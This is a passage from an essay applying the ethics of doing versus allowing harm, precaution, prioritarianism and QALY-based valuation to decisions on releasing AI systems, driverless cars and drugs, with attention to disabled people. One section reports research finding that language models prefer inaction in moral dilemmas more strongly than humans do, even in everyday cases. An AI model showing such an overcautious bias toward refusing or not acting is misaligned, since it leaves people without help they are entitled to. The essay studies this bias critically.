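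Shelly Kagan argues that attempts to define the distinction between doing and allowing harm fail. This would be a serious problem because, as Woollard (2024) points out in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, nobody can judge whether the distinction matters without knowing what it is. One natural test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This test gives the wrong answer when a king refuses food to his penniless younger brother, who starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed him, when he only let him starve. Another test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had behaved differently, but that makes every failure to rescue someone a case of doing harm.

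Jonathan Bennett did give a clear definition, on which an agent does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally, and Bennett concluded that the distinction has no importance in itself. Even Jeff McMahan, who has done much to refine the distinction, has doubts. In his 1993 article *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, he asks whether the way someone acts on one occasion could really matter more than an entire life that would otherwise continue.

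Woollard's account is a good reply to Kagan because it connects the definition to something people have reason to care about. But it explains only why harm done should count for more, not how much more, and people deciding about release need some idea of the amount.

### Harm multiplied by k

The simplest way to include the doctrine in the basic comparison is to multiply the harm from release by a number k. If k is 1, harm done and help withheld count equally. Waiting is then worth it only if

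k × (p0 − pT) × H > T × N × b

In the earlier example where six months of work lowered the risk only to 3%, waiting saved 400 healthy years and lost 600, which favoured release. If k is 2, the 400 counts as 800 and the developer should wait. Any k above 1.5 gives the same result.

A multiplier can also lengthen a delay. In the version where most of the repair came in the first two months, waiting the remaining four months saved 200 healthy years but lost 400, so two months was the best wait. If k is 2, those last four months break even, and if k is 3, the developer should wait the full six.

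For a product that replaces something dangerous, k determines how much safer the product must be. If k is 2, driverless cars must be more than 50% safer than human drivers for their release to do more good than harm. RAND's lower standard, 10% safer, is enough only if k is below about 1.1. Waymo's injury record is good enough for any k up to about 5.5. The true limit is probably higher, because the company's figures include crashes that other people caused.

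A fixed multiplier k is cruder than the doctrine, though. To forbid driving over the man on the road to save five people, k would have to be more than 5, but someone who refuses to kill him to save five is unlikely to agree to kill him to save seven. Many defenders of the doctrine treat it as a prohibition that can be overridden only when the stakes are very high, and they are usually vague about how high.

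The value of k may also differ from case to case. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan is a critic of the doctrine, but he thinks this does not follow, because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may matter a great deal in another. By the same reasoning, a value of k that is right for cases involving a runaway car may be wrong for those involving a chatbot.

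The driver knows that he will kill a particular man, whereas a release usually exposes many people to a small chance of harm. If the doctrine gave every such chance heavy weight, it would forbid almost everything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that any ordinary action may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so the doctrine seems to require people to do as little as possible.

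One plausible limit is to apply k only to people whose overall risk goes up because of the release. It would then not apply to most pedestrians in Waymo's cities, because they are safer among its cars than among human drivers. It would apply to wheelchair users if the software handled them worse than human drivers do. The limit seems reasonable because someone whose risk has gone down has gained from the release, even if they are later harmed.

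### Who holds the system back

A man with a boat who sees a swimmer in trouble and does not launch it may be behaving very badly, but he lets the swimmer die rather than killing her. A developer that never builds a system, or builds it and keeps it in the laboratory, is in a similar position, as OpenAI was when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a developer has the strongest case for using k, because it would do harm by releasing the system but only allow harm by waiting.

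That claim is weaker if the harm would come from misuse. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that when another person freely chooses to do harm, the responsibility is normally theirs, unless someone encouraged them or deliberately gave them the means. A developer that releases a model knowing it will help attackers isn't helping any particular attacker, but it is more involved than a stranger would be. A lower k may suit this case. When an AI agent does harm on its own, Woollard thinks the responsibility of designers and users depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish.

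Now suppose the boat's owner is willing to go and the swimmer is calling for help, but a harbour official chains the boat to the quay. A regulator that forbids a willing developer to serve a willing user is in the official's position. The official did not put the swimmer in danger, but stopped someone else from helping, which is more than failing to help.

In a similar case from McMahan, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the victim's enemy pulls it away. McMahan counts this as killing. On his account, a person who removes protection merely allows harm only if they provided the protection themselves, and only if it either needed their continuing effort or had not yet started to work. Neither the harbour official nor a regulator meets the first condition, because the boat and the AI belong to someone else.

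Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved". He thinks preventing a rescue is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse when the means of rescue do not belong to the person who blocks it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a separate category, between doing and allowing harm. Foot's account is the most favorable to the official, because it counts removing an obstacle to harm as allowing that harm.

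If blocking help is as bad as doing harm, the losses from delay need the same multiplier as the harm from release, so the two multipliers cancel. In the example above, the comparison goes back to 400 against 600, and the regulator should let the developer release the system.

But the official may have had a good reason. Suppose the boat could reach the swimmer only by going through a group of bathers. Chaining it up would then be like stopping the driver before he runs over the man on the road, and few people would say that a police officer who stopped him had killed the five. Blocking a rescue is much easier to justify when the rescuer is about to do serious harm to somebody else than when the chance of harm is small, which is why ambulances may go through red lights.

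California's order keeping Waymo off the freeways protects road crews from other people's cars. It is therefore easier to defend than a rule that stops a dying patient from taking a drug when she understands the risk and would bear all of it herself.

A company that removes a feature people already use is more like someone who takes hold of a drowning swimmer and then lets go. By McMahan's test, letting go can still count as allowing harm rather than causing it, because the help was the rescuer's own and needed continuing effort. A hosted AI model needs servers and staff for as long as people use it, so a company that shuts it down only stops helping. But if a program already installed on a user's own device needs nothing more from the company, disabling it remotely is closer to causing harm, like taking away a net that is already holding someone.

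McMahan's test leaves out what people gave up because they expected the help to continue. Suppose the man with the boat waves away two other boats and then turns back. The swimmer is worse off than if the man had never set out. A blind woman might take a job thirty miles away because a driverless car can get her there. If the company then withdraws the service, she may end up worse off than before she had it. The part of her loss that comes from relying on the service is closer to harm done than to help withheld. The company could reduce that loss by giving notice or by paying for other transport while she makes new arrangements.

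The table applies four philosophers' accounts to these cases.

| | Foot | Quinn | McMahan | Hanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A developer never releases a system** | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| **A regulator forbids its release** | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing |
| **A company shuts down a service it runs** | Allowing | Doing | Allowing | Preventing rescue, no worse than allowing |
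| **A company disables a program the user owns** | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Preventing rescue, worse than allowing |

Only Foot's account makes all four cases equal. The other three accounts imply a harsher judgment of the regulator than of the developer, so a regulator cannot simply adopt the developer's reasons for caution.

The table also shows that these categories tell us little about the people who go without. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips in November, in California because the state ordered it to and elsewhere by its own choice. By McMahan's test, the state did harm and the company allowed harm, but riders in both places lost the same service. An estimate of the cost of delay should therefore be the same for both groups, though the state and the company owe them different justifications.

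### Whether governments can use the distinction

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2006) that governments cannot rely on the distinction between causing harm and withholding help at all. They assume for the sake of argument that each execution deters about eighteen murders, as one study had estimated. A government must then choose between laws that include the death penalty and laws that do not. Both involve a great deal of government action, and the government knows that more innocent people will die under the second. Sunstein and Vermeule conclude that it cannot excuse those deaths as mere omissions.

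Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that the usual reasons for the distinction apply only to private people. A duty to help everyone in need would leave individuals little freedom to live their own lives, but an official cannot cite lost freedom as a reason for declining to prevent deaths. They imagine a monarch who writes the law on homicide and then claims a private person's liberty not to intervene when her subjects kill each other. By the same reasoning, a drug agency that refuses an approval has chosen a rule under which some patients will die, so k should be 1.

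Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, accepts that governments always act, but replies that acting and doing harm are different things. If your car is rolling towards a pedestrian, for example, you have to act to avoid doing harm. A government that is always acting can still do harm to some people while only allowing harm to others. It kills the prisoners it executes, but not the victims of murderers. Lee adds that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much, because it would mean that the federal government killed 12,545 people by repealing its speed limits in 1995. One study attributed that many deaths to the repeal over the next ten years.

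*Doing, Allowing, and the State* makes the same reply, but the two articles disagree about what follows from the state's duty to protect its citizens. Lee thinks this duty weakens the distinction between causing harm and withholding help. He imagines a prison camp guard who offers to free five children if a woman named Sophie shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but this is much less clear if they are her own. A government's relationship to its citizens is also closer than a stranger's.

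*Doing, Allowing, and the State* answers this kind of argument with the example of a bodyguard, who fails in her duty whether she lets someone punch her employer or punches him herself. A duty to protect people therefore strengthens both the reasons against harming them and the reasons for helping them, and the balance stays the same. Lee disagrees, because someone who owes you money and steals from you has broken the rule against theft but not yet the duty to repay. The bodyguard seems the better comparison for a safety regulator, whose job is to protect people from harm whatever its source.

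Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the deterrence studies highly suspect and defends a different distinction, between killing on purpose and failing to prevent a killing. That distinction may matter for executions, but it hardly helps with decisions about release, because a regulator does not intend anyone to die whether it approves a dangerous product or delays a useful one.

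Even if Lee is right that governments can either do harm or merely allow it, it does not follow that regulators should be extra cautious. When a regulator permits a product, the developer releases it, and *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that a state does not authorise something merely by failing to forbid it. On that view, a regulator that permits a harmful product allows harm, while one that bans a useful product blocks help. The distinction between doing and allowing would then count against the ban, though it would carry no weight if Sunstein and Vermeule are right instead.

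The rights of the people at risk give a regulator a better argument for caution. Road workers have a right not to be run over by Waymo's cars, and enforcing such rights is part of the state's job. An approval can also contribute to harm rather than merely allow it. If the FDA wrongly judges a drug safe and effective, doctors will prescribe it partly because of that judgement. A public agency that uses an AI system itself, for example to decide benefit claims, is responsible for any harm the system does.

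A related difficulty is that the state can stop people from helping themselves. If you tie my hands while someone attacks me, you share the blame for my injuries. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that a state that limits self-defence is not in the same position, because fair limits make each citizen safer overall. That reasoning could extend to drug regulation, since most people gain over a lifetime from a market without useless medicines. It is less convincing to a patient with a few months to live who could have had an unapproved drug through an arrangement like the parallel track for AIDS drugs, without making anyone else much worse off.

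### When precaution forbids everything

Regulators often justify delay with the precautionary principle. Sunstein and Vermeule describe it as the idea that people should act to prevent significant harm even if its causes are unclear and it is unlikely to happen. In its strong form, the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe.

Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including delay. Banning the insecticide DDT may prevent one kind of harm and allow malaria to spread. Driverless cars may kill people, but keeping them off the road may also kill people if human drivers are more dangerous. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people apply it to some risks and overlook others. They tend to notice the harm a new technology might do and treat present conditions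 as safe.

Weaker versions avoid this problem. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle requires decision-makers only to count uncertain harms, and they should count the uncertain benefits of release in the same way.

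Under another version, which applies to harm that nobody can undo, people should give something up to keep their options open. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. It should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before publishing them. But death during a delay is also irreversible, so this version does not always favour waiting.

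The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more precise rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Under this rule, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when they cannot estimate the probabilities reliably, the other options could turn out unacceptably badly, and they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.

The condition about gains is the important one here. A subscriber who waits a few weeks for a somewhat better assistant probably meets it. A patient with a fatal disease and no treatment does not, because the cautious option guarantees her only an early death. Gardiner's rule can therefore justify a short delay for most users of a dangerous system, but it does not support a delay that deprives some of them of nearly everything.

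### The vaccination experiments

People may also favour delay because causing harm makes them uncomfortable, whatever they believe about the doctrine. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

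Any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 makes the child safer, so a parent who cares only about survival should accept 9. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people gave an answer well below that. Among those people, the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. An answer of 5 implies a k of 2, because the person treats five deaths from the vaccine as equal to ten from the flu. Someone who accepts no risk gives flu deaths no weight.

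*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012) describes two variations of the experiment that had large effects. In the first, some children belonged to a group at risk of dying from the vaccine, but no test could identify them. People became more reluctant to vaccinate, even though the overall probability of death was the same. In the second, the researchers told people that the vaccine would kill the same children who would have died of the flu. This sharply reduced the bias, which suggests that people were partly reacting to the thought of a death that would not otherwise have happened.

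Omission bias also appears outside the laboratory. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist vaccination. But resisting vaccination may also have influenced their answers, since a mother who has already refused a vaccine has a reason to justify her decision.

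Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccination studies show an omission bias at all. Wider evidence suggests that the effect is real but moderate. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines 21 samples from 13 articles and finds an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between judgements of harmful actions and harmful omissions. The plausible range was wide (0.14 to 0.77), with some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions. Officials may therefore expect others to blame them more for a harmful approval than they would blame themselves, which fits the incentives at the FDA.

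Language models may have a stronger version of the same tendency. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked several models either to advise people facing realistic moral dilemmas or to answer as a person would. The models preferred inaction more strongly than human participants did. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they preferred inaction even in more everyday dilemmas, where the human participants showed no such bias. The models' answers also depended on whether a question was worded so that "yes" or "no" meant taking action.

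An earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. Newer models may do better. A company or agency that consults a model about a release can easily check for the problem by asking in one conversation whether to release the system and in another whether to hold it back, then seeing whether the two answers agree.

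### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect a related error, the tendency to prefer things as they are. Suppose someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse. The test is to ask them whether decreasing it would too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they cannot, they are probably biased towards the status quo.

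The length of a delay is such a quantity. Suppose a developer plans to release a system in six months, and its staff say that releasing it a month earlier would be a mistake. If they also reject releasing it a month later, they need a reason for choosing six months, such as an important safety test that ends then. In the example where most of the repair was complete after two months, they would have no such reason if k were 1. The test can also reveal impatience, since a manager who rejects any further delay should be able to say why the system was not ready a month ago.

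Another test is to imagine that the change has already happened. Suppose American cities had always had driverless taxis with Waymo's safety record, and a company proposed to replace them with human drivers, who would have more than five times as many injury crashes. Few city councils would agree. A council that keeps driverless cars out should therefore have a reason other than the crash rate. Jobs could be a consistent reason, since human drivers would gain work in the imaginary city and lose it in the real one. The risk that a whole fleet fails at once could be another.

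Someone may pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test and still favour a long delay, because the test concerns beliefs about which outcome would be better. A person may agree that a delay will lead to more deaths than it prevents, but think it wrong to cause deaths in order to prevent others. That position does not show the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord designed the test to detect.

### What the bias implies about the doctrine

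Baron and Ritov call the preference for omissions a bias because it prevents people from achieving their own goals. That is a fair description in the vaccine case, because the parent wants the child to live and the same child faces both risks. Quinn defends the doctrine on the grounds that it protects people from being sacrificed to the needs of others. This gives the parent no reason to prefer the risk of flu, since nobody else's needs are involved.

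The man on the road would die so that others could be saved, so a mistake about vaccines does not show that sparing him is a mistake. But the experiments do weaken the case for the doctrine somewhat. They show that people hesitate to act even when the doctrine gives them no reason to, and the same hesitation may explain some of the intuitions that philosophers cite to support the doctrine.

An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky raises a similar doubt, that the doctrine may merely reflect a tendency to mind losses more than missed gains. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice of two treatment programmes. When they said the cautious programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they said 400 people would die under it, only 22% did, although the outcome was the same.

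Frances Kamm replies with a case in which six healthy people all stand to lose their lives. A driver is taking five of them to hospital for protection against venomous snakes that will soon reach the town, and can get there in time only by running over the sixth, who is in the road. It still seems wrong to kill the one. This suggests that the doctrine does not depend on wording alone, though Kamm's argument relies on another intuition about a strange case.

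Whether people see conduct as doing harm or allowing it may depend on whether they already morally disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Fiery Cushman and colleagues that suggests this. When a critic says the FDA kills patients by delay, and a defender says it merely has not approved a drug yet, they may be expressing their verdicts on the agency more than giving reasons for them.

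If the doctrine is sound, it applies most strongly when one person bears the risk and another gets the benefit. That suggests using k for harm to bystanders and leaving it at 1 for users who knowingly accept a risk for their own sake. Suppose k is 2 for bystanders in the example where waiting saved 400 healthy years and lost 600. If bystanders would have suffered a quarter of the harm, the 400 becomes 300 + 2 × 100 = 500, and the developer should still release the system. If they would have suffered three-quarters of it, the total is 100 + 2 × 300 = 700, and the developer should wait. The decision changes when the bystanders' share passes one half. So k would hardly matter for a medicine, where patients bear nearly all the risk, but it could determine whether to release an AI agent that might break into strangers' websites.

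## Whether benefits to the worse off should count for more

The multiplier k gives more weight to the harm from release. A decision-maker can also give more weight to the benefits. In the opening example, counting badly off people's gains at 1.5 times their size raised the benefit from 600 healthy years to 900 and made release the better choice. Whether this is fair depends on why their gains should count for more and whether disabled people are badly off in the relevant sense.

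### Parfit's two children

The philosopher Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* starts with a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a painful condition. The family can move to a city, where the ill child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts rough numbers on how well off each child would be.

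| | Healthy child | Ill child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **City** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Suburb** | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The suburb produces more well-being, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the ill child. Parfit explains this with the Priority View, now called prioritarianism: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." If the family moves to the city, the ill child gains 1 unit and the healthy child loses 5, so the move is right only if a unit for the ill child counts more than five times as much as a unit for the healthy child. Parfit gives no figure for the weight and says people have to use their judgement. A prioritarian could therefore still choose the suburb.

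Prioritarians do not value equality for its own sake. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. The difference matters for the proposal to hold back driverless cars in Washington until wheelchair users can ride in them too. The delay would make blind people and wheelchair users more equal. Anyone who values equality in itself must count that as an improvement in one respect, even if no wheelchair user ever gains. A prioritarian would see no benefit in the delay unless it got wheelchair users a ride sooner.

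The formal version of prioritarianism adjusts each person's lifetime well-being using a curve that always rises but gets flatter, and the best outcome is the one with the highest total of these adjusted values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives several arguments for this approach. In one, from Matthew Adler, each person has a claim to the outcome in which they are better off. If two people would gain the same amount and only one can have it, their claims differ in strength only if it matters how well off they already are, and in that case the worse-off person surely has the stronger claim.

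Utilitarians, who count equal gains equally, can reply that this intuition comes from experience with money. An extra $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and people may reason the same way about units that already measure how much good something does. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Baron found some evidence for this in 2001, when their participants treated well-being itself as if each extra unit were worth less than the last. Their finding makes the intuition less reliable, though it doesn't show that the worse off have no special claim.

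### Weights for income

Two separate reasons for favouring a poor person are therefore easy to confuse. She may gain more from the same money, which is a fact about the size of her benefit, and she may also have a stronger claim to a gain of equal size, which is a moral view. Government economists have mostly tried to allow for the size of the benefit, using a weight based on income:

w = (reference income / person's income)^e

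The exponent e describes how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If e is 1.4, a dollar for someone at half the reference income gets a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6. The weight is about 4.7 at a third of the reference income and about 0.4 at twice the reference income.

Suppose an agency values driverless taxis by what passengers would pay for them. A blind woman on half the reference income would pay $3 extra for a ride that no driver can cancel, and a tourist on twice the reference income would pay $8 for the novelty. The tourist's ride seems more valuable until the agency applies income weights, which make the woman's ride count for $7.90 and the tourist's for $3.

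In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies they could use such weights. Its *Circular A-94* (2023), which covered federal spending, suggested setting e at 1.4 and using median US income as the reference. Agencies could make the weighted result their main estimate or report it as a supplement. The office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulation, the same month, and that version also recommended weighting, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

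Many specialists disliked the idea, including all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, who signed a letter against the draft weights. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of the office's peer reviewers, supported updating the guidance but was sceptical of explicit weights. A common objection is that weights can justify wasteful ways of helping the poor. A weight of 4.7 would justify a programme that spends $4 of a median household's money to give a poor household something worth $1, even though giving the poor household the $4 would help it far more.

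That objection is strong when money can buy a good substitute. A city that wants to help poor blind residents travel could pay for reliable taxis instead of speeding up the release of driverless ones. The objection is much weaker when no substitute exists, as for a patient whose disease has no treatment.

The guidance lasted little more than a year. On February 12, 2025, under the Trump administration, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the new Circular A-4 and restored the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies are to describe who gains and who loses, but they have no weights to apply. On April 8 the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), restored the 1992 text of Circular A-94 in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The office's list of memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 up to June 2026. Supporters have kept arguing for weights. The Washington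 Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends them on the grounds that a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it.

Income weights would be a mistake in the calculations that use healthy years, though. A healthy year counts the same for rich and poor, so there is no bias towards the rich to correct. The 2023 circular warned agencies to be careful about weighting values already averaged across incomes. The weight of 1.5 in the opening example can therefore be justified only by the moral claim, because the figure already includes the size of each person's benefit.

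Income is also a poor guide to how well off a disabled person is. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that someone with a disability may need more money than others to live equally well. The National Disability Institute estimated in 2020 that American households with a disabled adult need 28% more income to reach the same standard of living as households without one. On that estimate, a disabled person with the median income is about as well off as a non-disabled person with 78% of it, and should get a weight of about 1.4 instead of 1.

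### Priority for people at risk

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to badly off people's losses as well as their gains, so an advocate who applies the weight to people a product would help must also apply it to badly off people it would harm. In the opening example, waiting prevented the loss of 800 healthy years. Suppose a quarter of that loss would fall on people as badly off as the beneficiaries, such as wheelchair users whom a driverless car fails to recognise, or people who live on disability benefits and lose them through an AI agent's mistake. The weighted harm is then 600 + 1.5 × 200 = 900, the same as the weighted benefit. If more than a quarter would fall on such people, the developer should wait after all.

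Serious harm can also turn a well-off person into a badly off one. Suppose a prioritarian total adds up the square root of each person's healthy years, and a road worker who would have had 80 healthy years dies after 40. Her contribution falls from √80 to √40, a loss of about 2.62. If the same 40 years are divided among thousands of people who would each have had 50, the total rises by about 2.83. The beneficiaries' gains therefore count for only 8% more than the worker's loss, whereas weighting each year by people's starting levels would have put the difference at 26%.

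Some prioritarians apply the curve to people's prospects instead of to how their lives turn out. A worker whose risk of death rises by one in a million still expects almost 80 healthy years, so on their version the 26% still holds. For products that give many people a small benefit and kill a few, the choice between these versions can matter as much as the choice of weight.

It also matters who counts as worse off. Parfit considers people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the time, and people with more urgent needs. A patient who will die at thirty has a strong claim on any of these measures. A blind lawyer with a good income and a happy family may be better off overall than most sighted people but need transport more urgently than they do. Parfit gives a similar example of a disabled person whose need for a wheelchair may be more urgent than any need of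 an able-bodied person who is worse off overall. He thinks it would not be absurd to put urgent needs first, but notes that this differs from putting the worse off first. The choice of measure also affects arguments about when to build superintelligence, since an 85-year-old has little time to wait but has already had a long life.

### How QALYs count disabled lives

The healthy years in these calculations are QALYs, and the quality scores used to calculate them are often controversial. Researchers usually get the scores by asking members of the public to imagine having a condition. In one method, people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. Someone who thinks seven years in full health are as good as ten with the condition gives it a score of 0.7.

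Suppose a paralysed woman has a quality-of-life score of 0.7. A treatment that gives her ten more years of life produces 7 QALYs, compared with 10 for a nondisabled person in full health. A device that raises her score to 0.8 for ten years produces 1 QALY, but none for someone already in full health. Her low score therefore makes saving her life look less valuable and assistive technology look more valuable.

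Raising her score doesn't solve the problem. At 0.95, ten more years of her life would be worth 9.5 QALYs, nearly as much as anyone else's, but no device could add more than half a QALY over those years, however much she wanted it. Health economists sometimes call this the QALY trap. Most people think both that her life is worth as much as anyone's and that the device would do her a lot of good, but it is hard to express both views in a single score.

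The same scores affect the estimated harm from releasing an AI system. If a driverless car kills a wheelchair user who had forty years left at a score of 0.7, the calculated loss is 28 healthy years, compared with 40 for a pedestrian with the same number of years left at a score of 1. An engineer using these figures to decide which fault to repair would have less reason to repair the one that endangers wheelchair users.

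DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that using QALYs to value drugs discriminates against disabled people. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) is a private American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. DREDF points out that some health states score below zero, which implies that people in them would be better off dead, and that those people often disagree. Defenders of QALYs can correctly say that the scores apply equally to everyone and steer money towards treating disability, but this does little for someone who needs a drug to stay alive and would gain nothing from assistive technology.

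A partial solution is to count each added year of life equally for everyone and use the quality scores only for improvements in quality. ICER publishes such a measure alongside QALYs. In the driverless car example, the wheelchair user's death would count as 40 years lost. This is the better method for release decisions, because it no longer counts her life for less and still gives value to an assistive device.

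American law has moved in the same direction. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, from deciding coverage with a threshold based on QALYs or similar measures that discount a life because of disability. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA 2023) quotes the provision in a letter supporting a wider rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted in 2024. The rule bars hospitals and other organisations with HHS funding from limiting anyone's care using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) had welcomed the broad wording because a ban on QALYs alone would have left room for similar methods.

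The rule still allows researchers to use QALYs to compare improvements in quality of life. It also covers decisions by individual doctors. The Federal Register's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) gives the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. His doctor would normally put a patient with pneumonia on a ventilator, but refuses because he thinks the man's life is too poor to be worth prolonging. The rule prohibits this refusal, but would allow it if the ventilator would not work. HHS also warns about scoring tools that mistake disability for a sign of danger. One scale for brain injuries gives a worse score to patients who can't speak or move on command, which many people with cerebral palsy could never do. Hospitals planned to use this scale to ration care during the pandemic.

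These rules govern health care, so they would not normally stop an AI company from using QALYs to plan a release. But a company that did so would be discounting disabled people's lives in a way that Medicare is not allowed to.

### How disabled people rate their own lives

Many disabled people rate their lives much higher than others expect. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of 153 interviewees with serious and lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. In a 2021 survey of 714 American doctors led by Lisa Iezzoni, 82% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. Both results could be accurate, since a group can be doing fairly well and still be worse off than others on average. But they suggest that asking disabled people about their quality of life is better than relying on doctors'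 guesses.

The gap remains even with some of the most severe impairments. In 2011 researchers surveyed members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only about half the members replied, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to, so the true proportion who are happy could be lower.

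People might also rate their lives highly because they have lowered their standards for a good life. Jason Riis and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2005 by asking dialysis patients and healthy people to record their moods at random moments over a week. The two groups' moods were about equally good, though healthy people had expected the patients to be much less happy.

A less encouraging study, by the psychologist Richard Lucas in 2007, used long-running surveys in Germany and Britain to follow people before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction with life fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. This is stronger evidence than a single interview because it compares people with their earlier selves. But the study doesn't show how much of the fall came from the impairment itself and how much from losing a job, a partner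 or access to buildings with stairs.

These studies suggest that scores based on what the public imagines are often too low, but that a score of 1 for every disability would be too high. They also weaken the case for giving every disabled user a large priority weight. A developer who speeds up a product because they assume blind people are miserable may be right to hurry, but they are acting on a false belief.

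### Mere difference and the social model

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it doesn't in itself make people worse off. She thinks being disabled is like being gay in this respect. It can make life harder in a hostile society, and it can be bad for someone with particular plans. On the opposing view, disabled people would still be worse off because of their disabilities even if nobody treated them unfairly.

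Barnes accepts that disability rules out some good things, such as seeing a sunset for a blind person. But being male rules out giving birth, and few people conclude that being male is a misfortune. She also relies on what disabled people say about their own lives. Critics answer that people adapt to bad circumstances and come to value what they have. Barnes replies that the same argument would let a prejudiced majority dismiss gay people who say they are happy, so critics need some independent reason to think disability is bad before they can dismiss what disabled people say.

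One objection is that if disability is neutral, a driverless car that blinds a pedestrian has done no serious harm. Barnes can reply that it is wrong to change someone's body without consent, and that becoming disabled is usually painful and disruptive even if being disabled is not bad. A person who has arranged her life around seeing has to relearn how to work and travel if she goes blind. This reply accounts for most of what people fear about injury, but it implies that the harm shrinks once she has adapted, which many people who have lost their sight would dispute.

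The social model of disability, which British activists developed in the 1970s, instead distinguishes impairment, a feature of a person's body, from disability, the disadvantage that society adds. In *Disability And Progress*, Prenter gives the example of a wheelchair user who can't use her legs and is also disabled because there is no ramp. Someone can accept this distinction and still think, contrary to Barnes, that being unable to walk is somewhat bad.

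On the social model, much of what Justin Salisbury loses in Minneapolis comes from drivers who cancel his rides and a city laid out for cars. He doesn't have to show that blindness has ruined his life to claim transport. Nondisabled people already expect to be able to travel to work and read public information, and he can ask for the same as an equal. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson similarly criticised theories of justice that offer people help on the grounds that their lives are inferior, because she thought such help insults them.

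The social model also gives reasons to be cautious about treating technology as a cure. Prenter, who has a brain injury, says that text-to-voice tools save him hours each week. But he describes how governments moved money from Deaf schools to cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear some sound, and some children with implants ended up isolated in ordinary classrooms. If an AI product leads a government to cut human help, the benefit of releasing it early is smaller than a test of the product alone would suggest. Prenter also doubts that disabled people will be the first to benefit from AI, since they tend to have lower incomes and less access to new technology.

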